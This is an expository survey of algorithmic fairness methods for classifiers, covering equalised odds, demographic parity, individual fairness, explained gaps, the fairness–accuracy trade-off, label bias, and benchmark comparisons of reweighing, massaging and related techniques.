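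Equalised odds and parity conflict when base rates differ. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women would repay. A classifier approves 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not, in both groups. It satisfies equalised odds but approves 45 men (40 + 5) and only 24 women (16 + 8), a gap of 21 percentage points.

In general, a group's selection rate is

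base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

If the groups have the same true and false positive rates, subtracting one selection rate from the other gives

gap = difference in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the example, the gap is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the classifier approves defaulters at the same rate as people who repay, in which case its decisions are no better than random at identifying who will repay.

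If 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women would repay a loan, a perfect predictor approves exactly those 70 applicants and violates parity. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw in parity, since such a predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory". A lender that has to approve 35 men and 35 women instead must approve at least 15 women who would default and reject at least 15 men who would repay. Equal opportunity alone is compatible with parity. The lender could approve 40 men and 16 women who would repay, which is 80% of each group's good borrowers, and add 24 women who would default. Both selection rates are then 40%, but all the bad loans go to women.

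Hardt and colleagues achieve equalised odds by adjusting a trained classifier. Suppose the lender's model approves 80% of good borrowers and 10% of bad ones among men, but 60% and 20% among women, perhaps because it has less data on women. The algorithm minimises the expected loss under equalised odds by choosing four probabilities of approval, one for each combination of group and original decision. Here it leaves the women's decisions alone, keeps a random five sevenths of the men's approvals, and approves a random seventh of the rejected men. This changes the men's rates to 60% and 20% too, but lowers accuracy among men from 85% to 70%.

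Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in lowering accuracy for one group, even though it seems perverse. The lender now loses out when it predicts badly for women, so it has a reason to collect better data about them. If the model outputs scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the lender can use separate cut-offs for each group and may need less randomness. Either way, it needs to know each applicant's group when it decides.

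### When the labels are biased

Equalised odds treats the recorded label as the true outcome. If the label records a prejudiced decision, a classifier can satisfy the definition by repeating the prejudice. A classifier that reproduced the recorded outcomes of all ten job applicants would satisfy equalised odds perfectly, despite a 40-point gap in selection rates between the groups.

The loan figures can also describe hiring. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women were qualified for a job, and that employers hired only the 50 qualified men and 20 of the qualified women. The people hired have positive labels in the records. A classifier that accepts exactly the qualified people has equal selection rates. But measured against the recorded labels, its false positive rate is 0% for men and 30 / 80 = 37.5% for women, so it fails equalised odds.

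The main argument for parity is that the training labels may be unfair. Kamishima and colleagues observe that requiring the prediction to be independent of the sensitive attribute S allows for this possibility, whereas Hardt and colleagues' condition assumes that the labels are fair.

Exact parity gives the correct answer in the hiring example because equal numbers of men and women were qualified, but this does not justify exact parity in general. If only 40 women had been qualified, parity would have overcorrected, though its result would still have been closer to the truth than the records. An analyst therefore needs evidence, or at least an assumption, about the base rates that unbiased labels would have.

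The data cannot supply this, because the loan and hiring records contain identical numbers. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that criteria based only on the label, the prediction and the group, such as parity and equalised odds, cannot distinguish between some situations that differ in how the variables depend on one another. People may reasonably judge fairness differently in those situations.

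### Treating similar people similarly

Parity restricts the share of each group that a classifier selects, but not which people it selects. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives three examples of how selecting groups at equal rates can still be unfair to individuals.

In one example of parity without fairness, an organisation deliberately selects unqualified members of a minority so that their failure will justify discrimination later. In a milder version, auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates, and the firm takes less care to invite the strongest of them. In another example, which involves no bad faith, the most talented people in one community go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the wider population it is the other way round. An employer that looks for talent among people with a finance background will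 choose the wrong members of the community, even if it selects both groups at the same rate. Parity for a whole group also permits unequal treatment of its subgroups, as when correcting for sex among the ten applicants widened the gap between natives and non-natives.

The early methods offer some protection against poor selection within a group. Massaging promotes the deprived group's highest-ranked members, and the disparate-impact remover preserves everyone's rank within their group. But this protection depends on a good ranking, and Hardt and colleagues point out that a classifier may select qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another because it has little training data on the second. In the finance example, the classifier has to interpret the same feature differently for each group, which the two-model naive Bayes approach can do.

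Dwork and colleagues instead require individual fairness. Their definition needs a metric, a number d(x, y) that expresses how different two people are for the purpose of the decision. A classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome and must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people, where D measures the difference between their probabilities. For yes-or-no decisions, two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may have acceptance probabilities at most 10 percentage points apart. Random decisions are essential here, because a fixed cut-off accepts one person and rejects another who is almost identical. Within these limits, the decision-maker can minimise any loss it likes, and the best classifier is the solution of a linear program, a standard optimisation problem.

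Individual fairness implies parity when the groups are similar. If distances range from 0 to 1, the largest gap in positive-decision rates that an individually fair classifier can have equals the earthmover distance between the groups, the same quantity that Feldman and colleagues used to choose their repair. For example, if an analyst can pair every woman with a different man at an average distance of 0.05, the gap cannot exceed 5 percentage points.

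Parity between groups conflicts with treating similar people similarly when the groups differ a lot. Dwork and colleagues describe a minority that makes up 10% of a population. Nine tenths of its members have low credit scores, as do an equal number of people from the majority, and nearly everyone else has a high score. Under parity, minority members with low scores must see the better loan offer about as often as the majority does. Majority members with low scores must then see it equally often, because their scores are similar. Everyone therefore receives nearly the same treatment, and the scores are useless to the lender.

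Dwork and colleagues therefore suggest a compromise called "fair affirmative action", which requires parity and keeps the similarity condition within each group but relaxes it between groups. The algorithm matches minority members to majority members with as little total distance as possible, then treats each minority member like their counterparts.

The weak point of individual fairness is its similarity metric. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying one is among the most challenging parts of their framework, and imagine that a regulator or civil rights organisation might propose it. A metric based on past records could contain the same prejudice as the labels. It may also miss potential that people could not develop because of unequal access to resources. In that case, Dwork and colleagues suggest treating the strongest members of one group as similar to the strongest members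 of the other. The disparate-impact remover in effect does this for each feature, since it gives the same value to people with the same rank within their own groups.

### Explained and unexplained gaps

Another objection to parity is that part of a gap may have an acceptable explanation. On Census Income, men work 42.4 hours a week on average and women 36.4. Equalising their predicted incomes would mean predicting less for a man than for a woman who works the same hours. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, therefore split the gap into two parts:

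total gap = explained gap + unexplained gap

They illustrate this with an imaginary university that has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants.

| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Rate without bias | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The university accepts 41% of men and 19% of women, a gap of 22 points. To estimate each programme's acceptance rate without bias, written P\*, Žliobaitė and colleagues take the average of the men's and women's rates. The explained gap is the one that would remain if the university applied these rates to everyone:

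explained gap = Σ [P(e | men) − P(e | women)] × P\*(+ | e)

The sum covers every value e of the explanatory attribute, here the two programmes. For medicine the term is (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.2 = −0.12, and for computer science it is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.4 = 0.24. The two terms add up to an explained gap of 12 points, which leaves 10 points unexplained.

Žliobaitė and colleagues average the acceptance rates of men and women in each programme, regardless of how many of each applied. The university's overall acceptance rates were 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, and using these instead would raise the explained gap to 15.6 points. But medicine's rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women, whom the university treated unfairly, so using it would attribute some of the bias against women to their choice of programme. The average relies on a simple model in which men and women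 in each programme are equally capable, and prejudice adds a fixed bonus to men's scores and subtracts the same amount from women's.

Applicants' choice of programme can explain the whole gap, as it did at the University of California, Berkeley. In autumn 1973 Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study, but a comparison within departments showed a small bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to departments that were harder to enter. The total gap can also hide discrimination. If the men and women in the table swapped their preferences, and each programme kept its acceptance rates for men and for women, the university would accept 31% of women and 29% of men, even though women had lower acceptance rates than men in both programmes. A method that aimed at parity would then take places away from women.

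Local massaging divides the records by the explanatory attribute, trains a ranker within each division and changes the labels closest to the decision boundary until both groups have the rate P\*. In the table, it promotes 40 women and demotes 10 men in medicine, and promotes 10 women and demotes 40 men in computer science. Ordinary massaging would promote 110 women and demote 110 men, instead of 50 of each, and would close the whole gap.

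Local preferential sampling duplicates and drops records near the decision boundary in each division. The published algorithm halves the number of records to duplicate and drop, which would raise women's acceptance rate in medicine to only 17.5%. The halving is probably a misprint, because the method removed nearly all of the unexplained gap in the experiments on Census Income.

In those experiments, Žliobaitė and colleagues trained decision trees on 15,696 records and treated each feature in turn as the explanation. With marital status as the explanation, the ordinary versions of massaging and preferential sampling overcorrected and left men worse off than comparable women. The local versions brought the unexplained gap close to zero for almost every explanatory feature, though local massaging did less well with family relationship. The local methods worked less well on the Dutch census,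 where no feature is strongly related to sex.

Several attributes, such as working hours and experience, can explain a gap at once, but few people share any one combination of values. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore grouped similar people with a clustering algorithm, leaving out features closely tied to sex, and used the groups as the explanatory attribute. The local methods again removed the unexplained gap without overcorrecting.

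The result depends on which features count as explanations. Family relationship explains much of the income gap on Census Income, but it nearly reveals sex, so accepting it as an explanation is close to accepting sex itself. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice to the law or to experts in the field. They also assume that past decision-makers discriminated directly by sex and not through the explanatory attribute. If the imaginary university had offered fewer places in medicine because women wanted to study it, the 12 explained points would be discrimination too, and the local methods would preserve them.

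## What equal selection rates cost in accuracy

Requiring a classifier to select two groups at the same rate limits the rules it can use. Measured against the recorded labels, the best rule that meets this requirement is at most as accurate as the best unrestricted rule, and usually less accurate. Kamiran and Calders worked out the smallest possible loss of accuracy.

### The price of each point

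They start with an imaginary perfect classifier whose predictions all match the records. Its selection-rate gap is the gap in the labels. Changing any prediction costs one correct answer, or 1/n of accuracy, where n is the number of people. If n_b and n_w are the sizes of the deprived and favoured groups, accepting one more member of the deprived group narrows the gap by 1/n_b, and rejecting one more member of the favoured group narrows it by 1/n_w. The opposite changes lose accuracy and widen the gap, so the best classifier makes neither. A change in the smaller group closes more of the gap for the same loss, so the cheapest method is to change only that group's predictions:

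accuracy lost = min(n_b, n_w) / n × reduction in the gap

If the number of positive predictions has to stay the same, each extra acceptance needs a rejection. A pair of changes costs 2/n and narrows the gap by 1/n_b + 1/n_w, so

accuracy lost = 2 × (n_b / n) × (n_w / n) × reduction in the gap

On Census Income, where women make up 33.2% of the records, closing the 19.45-point gap between men and women lowers accuracy by at least 0.332 × 19.45 = 6.4 points. The classifier would have to label about 3,150 low-earning women as high earners, and the share of positive predictions would rise from 24% to 30%. If that share stays at 24%, accuracy falls by 0.443 × 19.45 = 8.6 points, which matches the 8.6% of records that massaging relabels.

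The accuracy lost for each point cut from the gap in selection rates depends only on the sizes of the groups. The loss is largest when the groups are equal in size, at half a point. For a minority that makes up 5% of the population, it is 0.05 points, or 0.095 if the overall share of positives is held fixed.

Real classifiers make mistakes, and reversing a wrong prediction makes it right. If a fraction a of predictions is correct, reversing a random prediction loses a correct answer with probability a and gains one with probability 1 − a. The expected loss is 2a − 1 correct predictions per reversal, so both formulas are multiplied by this factor. For a decision tree with 86.05% accuracy, the factor is 0.72.

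This assumes that the reversed predictions are as likely to be correct as any others, which is not quite true of Census Income. Only about 11% of the women are high earners, so if a tree does better than chance, more than 89% of its rejections of women are correct. Reversing one of those rejections at random reduces the expected number of correct predictions by at least 0.78.

### Changing the least certain predictions

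Kamiran and Calders describe this fixed loss of accuracy as potentially bad news, but most models also produce a score, which can be used to choose more carefully whose predictions to change. If a person has a probability p of a positive label, switching from the more likely label to the less likely one lowers the expected number of correct predictions by |2p − 1|, which is almost zero when p is near 50%.

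Suppose a model accepts 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. Among the rejected women, ten have a probability of 45%, ten have 35%, ten have 25%, and the rest have lower probabilities.

| Women accepted next | Remaining gap | Correct predictions lost | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 45% | 20 points | 1 | 0.5 points |
| Ten at 35% | 10 points | 3 | 1.5 points |
| Ten at 25% | 0 points | 5 | 2.5 points |

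Closing the gap in selection rates lowers accuracy by 4.5 points in total, whereas a perfect classifier with the same gap would lose 15. Closing the last ten points of the gap lowers accuracy five times as much as closing the first ten, so an analyst who can tolerate a small gap avoids much of the loss.

Kamiran and Calders measured this curve on Census Income rather than deriving it mathematically. They used a decision tree, a three-nearest-neighbour model and naive Bayes, and found that separate cut-offs on the scores did considerably better than random reversals. When preferential sampling cut the tree's gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points, accuracy fell by 1.75 points. By the formulas, random reversals would have lowered it by about 3.1 points, or 4.2 with the positive share fixed.

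### The best rule when the protected attribute is available

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that no other use of the protected attribute outperforms a separate cut-off for each group when selection rates must be equal. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) extended the result in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* to classifiers that may keep a limited gap between the groups' selection rates, or must reach a given ratio between them, such as four-fifths.

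Accepting a person whose probability of a positive label is p, instead of rejecting them, changes the expected number of correct predictions by 2p − 1. Once the two groups' selection rates are fixed, accuracy is therefore highest when the classifier accepts the people with the highest probabilities in each group, which means using one cut-off per group.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the cut-offs explicitly:

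favoured group: 1/2 + λ / (2 × the group's share of the population)

deprived group: 1/2 − λ / (2 × the group's share of the population)

At λ = 0 both groups' cut-offs are 50%. The analyst raises λ until the gap in selection rates is small enough. The smaller group's cut-off moves further, because each changed decision in that group closes more of the gap. On Census Income, the women's cut-off falls by two points for every point that the men's rises.

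This lets us estimate the best trade-off on a dataset from only each person's probability and group. Sharma and colleagues' method computes the cut-offs, expected number of errors and remaining gap for a given λ, then searches for the λ that gives the desired gap. They compared this limit with several existing methods, including Agarwal and colleagues' repeated reweighting, on simulated data, photographs and Census Income. All the methods made more errors than the limit at the same gap, except one that computes a different lower bound. Many also missed the lowest possible error when fairness required no correction, so some of the accuracy loss that a benchmark attributes to fairness may come from training. The limit for Census Income is less certain because the probabilities came from a logistic regression, and a better model might beat that limit.

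### The best rule when it is not

Separate cut-offs need S for every decision. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived the most accurate rule without it. Let q be the probability, judging by the features, that a person belongs to the favoured group, and let Q be that group's share of the population. For the selection-rate gap, the rule is to accept a person if

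p > 1/2 + λ × (q − Q)

In Census Income, Q is 0.67. With λ = 0.3, someone recorded as a "husband" has q close to 1 and needs a probability above 60%, while someone recorded as a "wife" has q close to 0 and needs only 30%. Someone whose features give no information about sex has q = 0.67 and keeps the ordinary cut-off of 50%. If S is a feature, q is always 0 or 1, and the rule reduces to one cut-off per group.

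An analyst can apply the rule by training two ordinary models, one to predict the label and one to predict the group, and can then vary λ without retraining either. On German Credit, with age as the protected attribute, this method was competitive with Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint and had lower balanced error when the gap had to be small.

Leaf relabelling, an early method, already used this rule implicitly. It ranks leaves by the gap closed per point of accuracy lost, which is equivalent to comparing each leaf's share of positive labels with 1/2 + λ × (q − Q), where q is the favoured group's share of the leaf and Q is its share of the whole dataset. In the tree for the ten job applicants, the healthcare and education leaves both change at λ = 1, which is why they tied in the ranking. Relabelling therefore makes good use of a given tree, and any remaining weakness comes from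 how the tree divides people.

The theory also helps explain other results. The adjusted naive Bayes model already uses group cut-offs, so only better probability estimates can improve it. Massaging, reweighing and sampling produce a classifier that does not use S as an input. Lipton and colleagues prove that such a classifier cannot be more accurate than group cut-offs with the same two selection rates, and is less accurate unless the decisions are identical.

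Using a covariance constraint to equalise selection rates may also change which people are selected. In one simulation of 2,000 job applicants, past hiring had depended only on work experience. Men averaged about 11 years and women about 5, and women tended to have longer hair. The constraint raised the selection-rate ratio from 0.26 to 1.05, partly by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience, whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with less.

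Accuracy fell from 96% to 74%. Most of that loss was unavoidable, because experience determines nearly every label in the simulation. A calculation from its settings puts the loss at about 17 points even with the best cut-off for each group. The classifier trained with the covariance constraint uses hair length, but so would the most accurate rule without S, because hair length helps to predict sex and therefore affects q.

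The accuracy lost to the constraint also depends on how closely the label and the group are related. In Menon and Williamson's example, a single feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The label is positive when x is above 0, and one group contains the cases where x is above t. If t = 0, the group and the label coincide. Closing the 100-point gap in selection rates then lowers accuracy by 50 points, so the classifier is no better than guessing. If t = 0.5, the gap is 67 points and closing it lowers accuracy by 17. Menon and Williamson also found that the trade-off is a straight line when the feature determines the label and a curve when the label is uncertain. This agrees with Kamiran and Calders's results for perfect classifiers and rankers.

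Recent work has extended the theory beyond two groups and two outcomes. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives optimal classifiers for several protected attributes at once, under a limit on either the gap or the ratio. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) does the same for decisions with more than two outcomes.

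### When the recorded labels are wrong

These results measure accuracy against the recorded labels, so they can mislead when those labels reflect prejudice. In the earlier hiring example, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women were qualified, but employers hired all 50 qualified men and only 20 of the qualified women. The table compares three classifiers, assuming each accepts only qualified people.

| Classifier | Men accepted | Women accepted | Agreement with the records | Agreement with true qualifications |
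|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 50 | 20 | 100% | 85% |
| Equal rates, same total as the records | 35 | 35 | 85% | 85% |
| Equal rates, at the men's rate | 50 | 50 | 85% | 100% |

The classifier in the last row is 15 points more accurate than the records, although equal selection rates appear to cost the 15 points that the theorem for perfect classifiers predicts. The middle row keeps the overall share of positive predictions fixed, as massaging does. The number of mistakes stays the same, but they now fall equally on men and women. An employer would need more than 70 vacancies to do better.

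The benefit depends on how wrong the records are. If k of the 100 women were qualified, with k between 20 and 50, copying the records makes k − 20 mistakes and accepting 50 women makes 50 − k. Equal rates are therefore more accurate if more than 35 women were qualified.

In practice a learning algorithm also has to work out which of the rejected women were qualified. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2020) asked when a fairness constraint enables an algorithm to find the best classifier despite biased training data. They assume that the best rule would accept the same share of both groups and that its decision would differ from the true label for a random share e of each group. The training data are biased because some of the deprived group's positive records are missing or labelled negative.

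Suppose e is 20%, a third of the population is in the deprived group, and employers mislabelled 40% of that group's positive cases. Among the deprived people whom the best rule would accept, 80% are truly positive but only 48% are recorded as positive, so an ordinary algorithm rejects the whole group. If selection rates must be equal, the algorithm could do this only by rejecting everyone in the favoured group too, which would add far more errors than it avoids. It therefore accepts part of each group. It picks the right people from the deprived group because 48% of those the best rule accepts are recorded as positive, compared with 12% of the others.

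In general, if r is the deprived group's share of the population and v the share of its positive labels that are wrongly recorded as negative, equal selection rates recover the best classifier when

1 − 2e > 2 × r × v × (1 − e)

In the example, 0.6 is well above 0.21. This condition is a special case of a theorem in Sharma and Deshpande (2023), *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* The theorem contradicts Blum and Stangl, who had called demographic parity inadequate for mislabelled as well as missing records. Their counterexample involves only missing records. If half of the deprived group's positive cases are missing, the best rule accepts half of the favoured group but only a third of the recorded deprived group. Requiring equal rates then forces the algorithm to accept people it should reject. This problem does not arise with mislabelling, which leaves everyone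 in the data.

Aiming for equal selection rates, as the early methods do, can therefore correct records in which employers turned down qualified women, but not records from a bank that never lent to good borrowers from a minority group. Blum and Stangl found that equal opportunity works in both cases. If the bias affects positive cases at random, those still recorded as positive are a representative sample, so the best rule's true positive rate doesn't change. When the deprived group is at most a quarter of the population and e is below a third, equal opportunity recovers the best rule however strong the bias.

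They also studied a form of reweighing that changes only the weights of the deprived group's positive records. In the hiring example, it counts each hired woman four times, so the weighted hiring rate for women is 50%, the same as for men. This lowers the women's cut-off from 50% to 20% and keeps the men's at 50%. Kamiran and Calders' original weights also multiply the women's odds by four relative to the men's, but they adjust both groups. The cut-offs become 32% for women and 65% for men, although nothing is wrong with the men's labels.

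This kind of weighting works for either bias alone but can fail when both occur. Suppose a quarter of each group is truly positive, and the deprived group has 20 positive and 60 negative cases. If employers mislabel 10 of the positive cases as negative and 40 of the negative records are missing, the data contain 10 positive cases out of 40, still a quarter. The weights all equal 1 and correct nothing. Half of the people who deserve acceptance now have a negative label, so accepting all of them produces as many errors on the data as rejecting the whole group. Equal opportunity can still recover the right rule in such cases.

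These theorems make strong assumptions. The groups must truly have equal base rates, the training data must be unlimited, and the bias must be random within the group. If bias affected mothers more than other women, for example, a classifier could rank women in the wrong order, and equalising the rates would not correct that. Sharma and Deshpande allow the noise to vary between people up to a limit. They also extend the results on equal opportunity to arbitrary data if the classifier can abstain on uncertain cases. But they concede that such simple models cannot faithfully represent real historical bias.

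Direct tests need data with both flawed and corrected labels, and such data are rare. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses celebrity photographs for which other researchers had corrected inconsistent labels of whether the person's mouth was slightly open. Training an image classifier on the corrected labels rather than the originals improved its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 10.18% on corrected test labels. Modelling how the bias arose also improved results on the corrected labels. These results support the claim that correcting for bias can raise true accuracy, although the method is not one of the early ones and a facial feature is much simpler to judge than a person's suitability for a job.

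*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) introduced label bias by changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. This harmed fairness much more than under-representing the group did, and even weak label bias could have a sizable effect. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites several modelling tasks in which researchers improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or accounting for bias in existing data. Fairness there usually means similar error rates across groups, so these gains do not show that selection rates could be equalized without losing accuracy.

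## How the methods compare in benchmarks

Theory about the accuracy lost to fairness gives the best result any method could reach, but not how close real software comes to it. Researchers who proposed the early methods usually compared them with a few others, using data and settings they chose themselves. A benchmark runs many methods on the same data, prepared the same way, and evaluates them with the same measures.

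### A shared test bed

Friedler and colleagues built an open test bed and ran four early methods on it: the disparate-impact remover, the two naive Bayes models, the prejudice remover and the covariance constraint. They did not test reweighing, massaging or sampling. They used the training part of Census Income, German Credit, the 118 firefighters from the *Ricci* case, and two versions of the Broward County criminal records. One version labels 6,167 people by any rearrest within two years, and the other 4,010 people by rearrest for a violent crime. They randomly split each dataset ten times, using two thirds for training and one third for testing, and tried many settings of each method, such as values of η from 0 to 300.

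No method was both fairer and more accurate than the rest on all five datasets, and a single method's results varied greatly between random splits. On Census Income with sex as S, the covariance constraint arguably had the best balance of accuracy and selection-rate ratio, but its ratio had a large standard deviation across splits.

Data preparation also affected the results. When race was coded with several values instead of two, support vector machines trained on repaired features were consistently less accurate. Friedler and colleagues suspect that the remover loses more information when it has fewer people in each group to estimate distributions from. Using several values instead of two affected fairness less than accuracy.

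Friedler and colleagues also checked whether the many published fairness measures produce different results, and found two families. The selection-rate gap and ratio rise and fall together. Measures that compare the groups' error rates also move together, and they follow overall accuracy. The conflict between fairness and accuracy therefore mostly concerns selection rates. This fits the conflict between equalised odds and parity, because when base rates differ, a classifier with equal error rates has a wider selection-rate gap the better it separates the two labels. Friedler and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error rates and either the selection-rate gap or the ratio.

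### Why results change from split to split

Some of the variation is sampling error. A third of German Credit is 333 people, about 103 of them women. If a fixed classifier gave 70% of each sex a good rating, the gap between the sexes' rates on a random third of the data would vary with a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points. The gap in the whole dataset's labels is only 7.5 points. The *Ricci* test sets had about 39 people, so one promotion could move a group's selection rate by several points.

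Schelter, He and colleagues (2019), in *FairPrep*, found other causes in the test bed's code. The test bed chose each method's settings by their results on the test data, which inflates the scores of any method with adjustable settings. It tuned the fairness methods but left the underlying classifiers at their default settings. It also did not fix the random seeds, so Schelter and colleagues could not reproduce the published results directly.

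To measure the effect of tuning, Schelter and colleagues ran 1,344 experiments on German Credit. They combined logistic regression and decision trees with reweighing, the remover at repair levels of 0.5 and 1, and two post-processing methods, using 16 random seeds. In many cases, tuning the classifier raised accuracy and made the fairness results less variable. With reweighing and the remover, the selection-rate ratio became less variable for both classifiers. They conclude that the instability in earlier studies often comes from not tuning the classifiers. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because their test sets had only 200 people. On test sets of that size, the gap between groups for a fixed classifier would vary by about 6 points.

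The scale of the features also affected accuracy. On the firefighters' data, logistic regression often got fewer than half of its predictions right when the numeric features kept their original scales. Decision trees, which only compare each feature with a cut-off, were unaffected.

Friedler and colleagues removed the 2,399 Census Income records with missing values. Only 14% of these records belong to high earners, compared with 24% of the complete records, and the native country is missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people. Schelter and colleagues filled in the missing values instead, and this did not significantly change the selection-rate ratio.

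A dataset is a poor test of fairness methods if an ordinary classifier's fairness gap on it is small compared with the variation between splits. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) checked for this by training ordinary classifiers ten times on each dataset, with different splits and random seeds.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Average selection-rate gap (points) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
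| Census Income | Sex | 16.7 | 0.7 |
| COMPAS | Race | 16.8 | 3.5 |
| American Community Survey, income | Sex | 9.1 | 0.3 |
| German Credit | Sex | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| German Credit | Age | 12.2 | 6.0 |
| Bank marketing | Age | 10.9 | 4.3 |

They advise against using German Credit and the bank data to assess fairness. Halving the sex gap on German Credit would change it by less than one standard deviation, so a single split could easily hide a real improvement or show a false one.

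### Scoring labels or scoring predictions

In 2025 Oldfield and colleagues published a benchmark for pre-processing methods, also called FairPrep but unrelated to Schelter and colleagues' framework. They first measured each dataset after processing, before training any classifier. The table shows the selection-rate ratio calculated from the labels.

| Dataset | Untreated | Reweighing | Disparate-impact remover | Learned fair representations |
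|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 0.360 | 1.000 | 0.360 | 0.601 |
| COMPAS | 0.788 | 1.000 | 0.788 | 0.786 |
| German Credit | 0.897 | 1.000 | 0.897 | 1.000 |

The ratios in the third column depend only on the labels and the groups. The remover changes neither, so the ratios can't show whether it has an effect by itself, though Oldfield and colleagues take them as a sign that it has little. It would score 0.360 on Census Income even if it erased every trace of sex from the features. Reweighing scores 1.000 on every dataset by design, and neither method's score predicts what a classifier trained on the data will do.

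The learned fair representations method achieved its perfect ratio on German Credit by giving everyone a positive label. It cut the share of positive labels from 53% to 3% on COMPAS and from 24% to 9.5% on Census Income.

Oldfield and colleagues report results for the predictions of a logistic regression trained on Census Income with reweighing, at every cut-off from 0.01 to 0.99. Over most of that range, selection rates were closer to parity than without reweighing and balanced accuracy was comparable, but the difference in error rates still fluctuated. The remover's score also changes considerably when it is calculated from predictions. In del Barrio and colleagues' test, the remover brought the ratio for a logistic regression on census data close to 1.

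### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, scored predictions on a much larger scale. They tested 17 methods, counting variants of the same method separately, on Census Income, COMPAS, German Credit, the bank marketing data and a survey of medical spending. These five datasets gave eight tasks because some have two protected attributes. They used seven classifiers, four of them neural networks, and repeated every combination 50 times with a new data split each time.

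Overall, the methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases and significantly reduced accuracy in 66%. The table gives the average rank of four early methods among the 17, where 1 is best.

| Method | Selection-rate gap | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in error rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 5 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Disparate-impact remover | 8 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Prejudice remover | 6 | 8 | 13 | 7 |
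| Learned fair representations | 2 | 3 | 15 | 14 |

Learned fair representations ranked best of the 17 methods on the selection-rate gap but near the bottom on accuracy. A classifier that gives everyone the same prediction has no gap in selection rates or true positive rates, but its error rates differ between groups by exactly the difference in base rates, which is why the method ranks so low on the error-rate gap. Chen and colleagues found that learned fair representations caused a large loss of predictive performance in 89% of cases. Reweighing significantly reduced performance in only 27%, the lowest share of any method.

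Chen and colleagues also tested whether each method beats a crude way of trading accuracy for fairness. Their baseline replaced a random 10% of the original model's predictions with the more common label, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. Reweighing either beat this baseline or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of runs, more than any other method. It worsened both fairness and performance in 12% of runs, compared with 25% across all methods.

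Random changes are an easy baseline to beat, since Kamiran and Calders had already shown that separate cut-offs do considerably better. Chen and colleagues found that reweighing had the best trade-off in 13% of scenarios, the prejudice remover in 18%, the disparate-impact remover in 27% and Fairway in 30%. Fairway is a newer method that discards ambiguous training records and then tunes the model for both accuracy and fairness. Reweighing is thus the method least likely to do harm, but it often closes less of the gap than the best alternative.

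The best method also varied by task. The disparate-impact remover had the best trade-off in 46% of scenarios on Census Income with race as the protected attribute, 11% with sex, and none on the bank data, where reweighing did best in 43%. Three of the eight tasks use German Credit or the bank data, which Han and colleagues advise against using, so some of these differences between tasks may be noise.

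Han and colleagues compared only in-processing methods, in 45,079 runs on 14 datasets. They included the prejudice remover, but the best trade-off came from a newer penalty, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures any form of statistical dependence between the predictions and S. For most methods, penalty strength controlled the trade-off predictably.

### Privacy-protected synthetic data

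Organisations that cannot share personal records sometimes release artificial ones with similar statistical patterns. Differential privacy guarantees that any one person's record has little effect on what they release. The privacy budget, ε, sets the strength of this guarantee. At ε = 0.05, including or excluding one person changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 1.05. The noise that provides this protection can widen gaps between groups.

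In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained classifiers on such data with twelve privacy budgets from 0.05 to 20, then tested them on real records. They used Census Income, COMPAS, income data for Utah from the American Community Survey, and an artificial dataset with known biases. They ran each experiment with 20 random seeds.

Reweighing was the most consistent pre-processing method. It narrowed the selection-rate gap at every privacy level, but it lost some accuracy and did less to narrow the gap in true positive rates. Learned fair representations reached the smallest gaps and lost the most accuracy. On COMPAS, some of these runs erased one of the two labels entirely, so no classifier could be trained. The disparate-impact remover gave almost the same results as no correction.

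The best trade-offs came from post-processing methods that change uncertain predictions or equalise error rates. In the main experiments, Angelozzi and Arcolezi adjusted these methods on real records but applied reweighing only to the noisy synthetic data. This gave post-processing an advantage, and the privacy guarantee did not cover the people whose records were used for the adjustment.

### Software that differs from the papers

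Angelozzi and Arcolezi suspect that the disparate-impact remover did poorly because their data did not meet its requirements. Feldman and colleagues discarded features with unordered categories, but benchmarks usually keep them and convert each category into a yes-or-no column, such as whether a person is a husband. Han and colleagues' version of Census Income has seven numeric features but 101 columns after this conversion.

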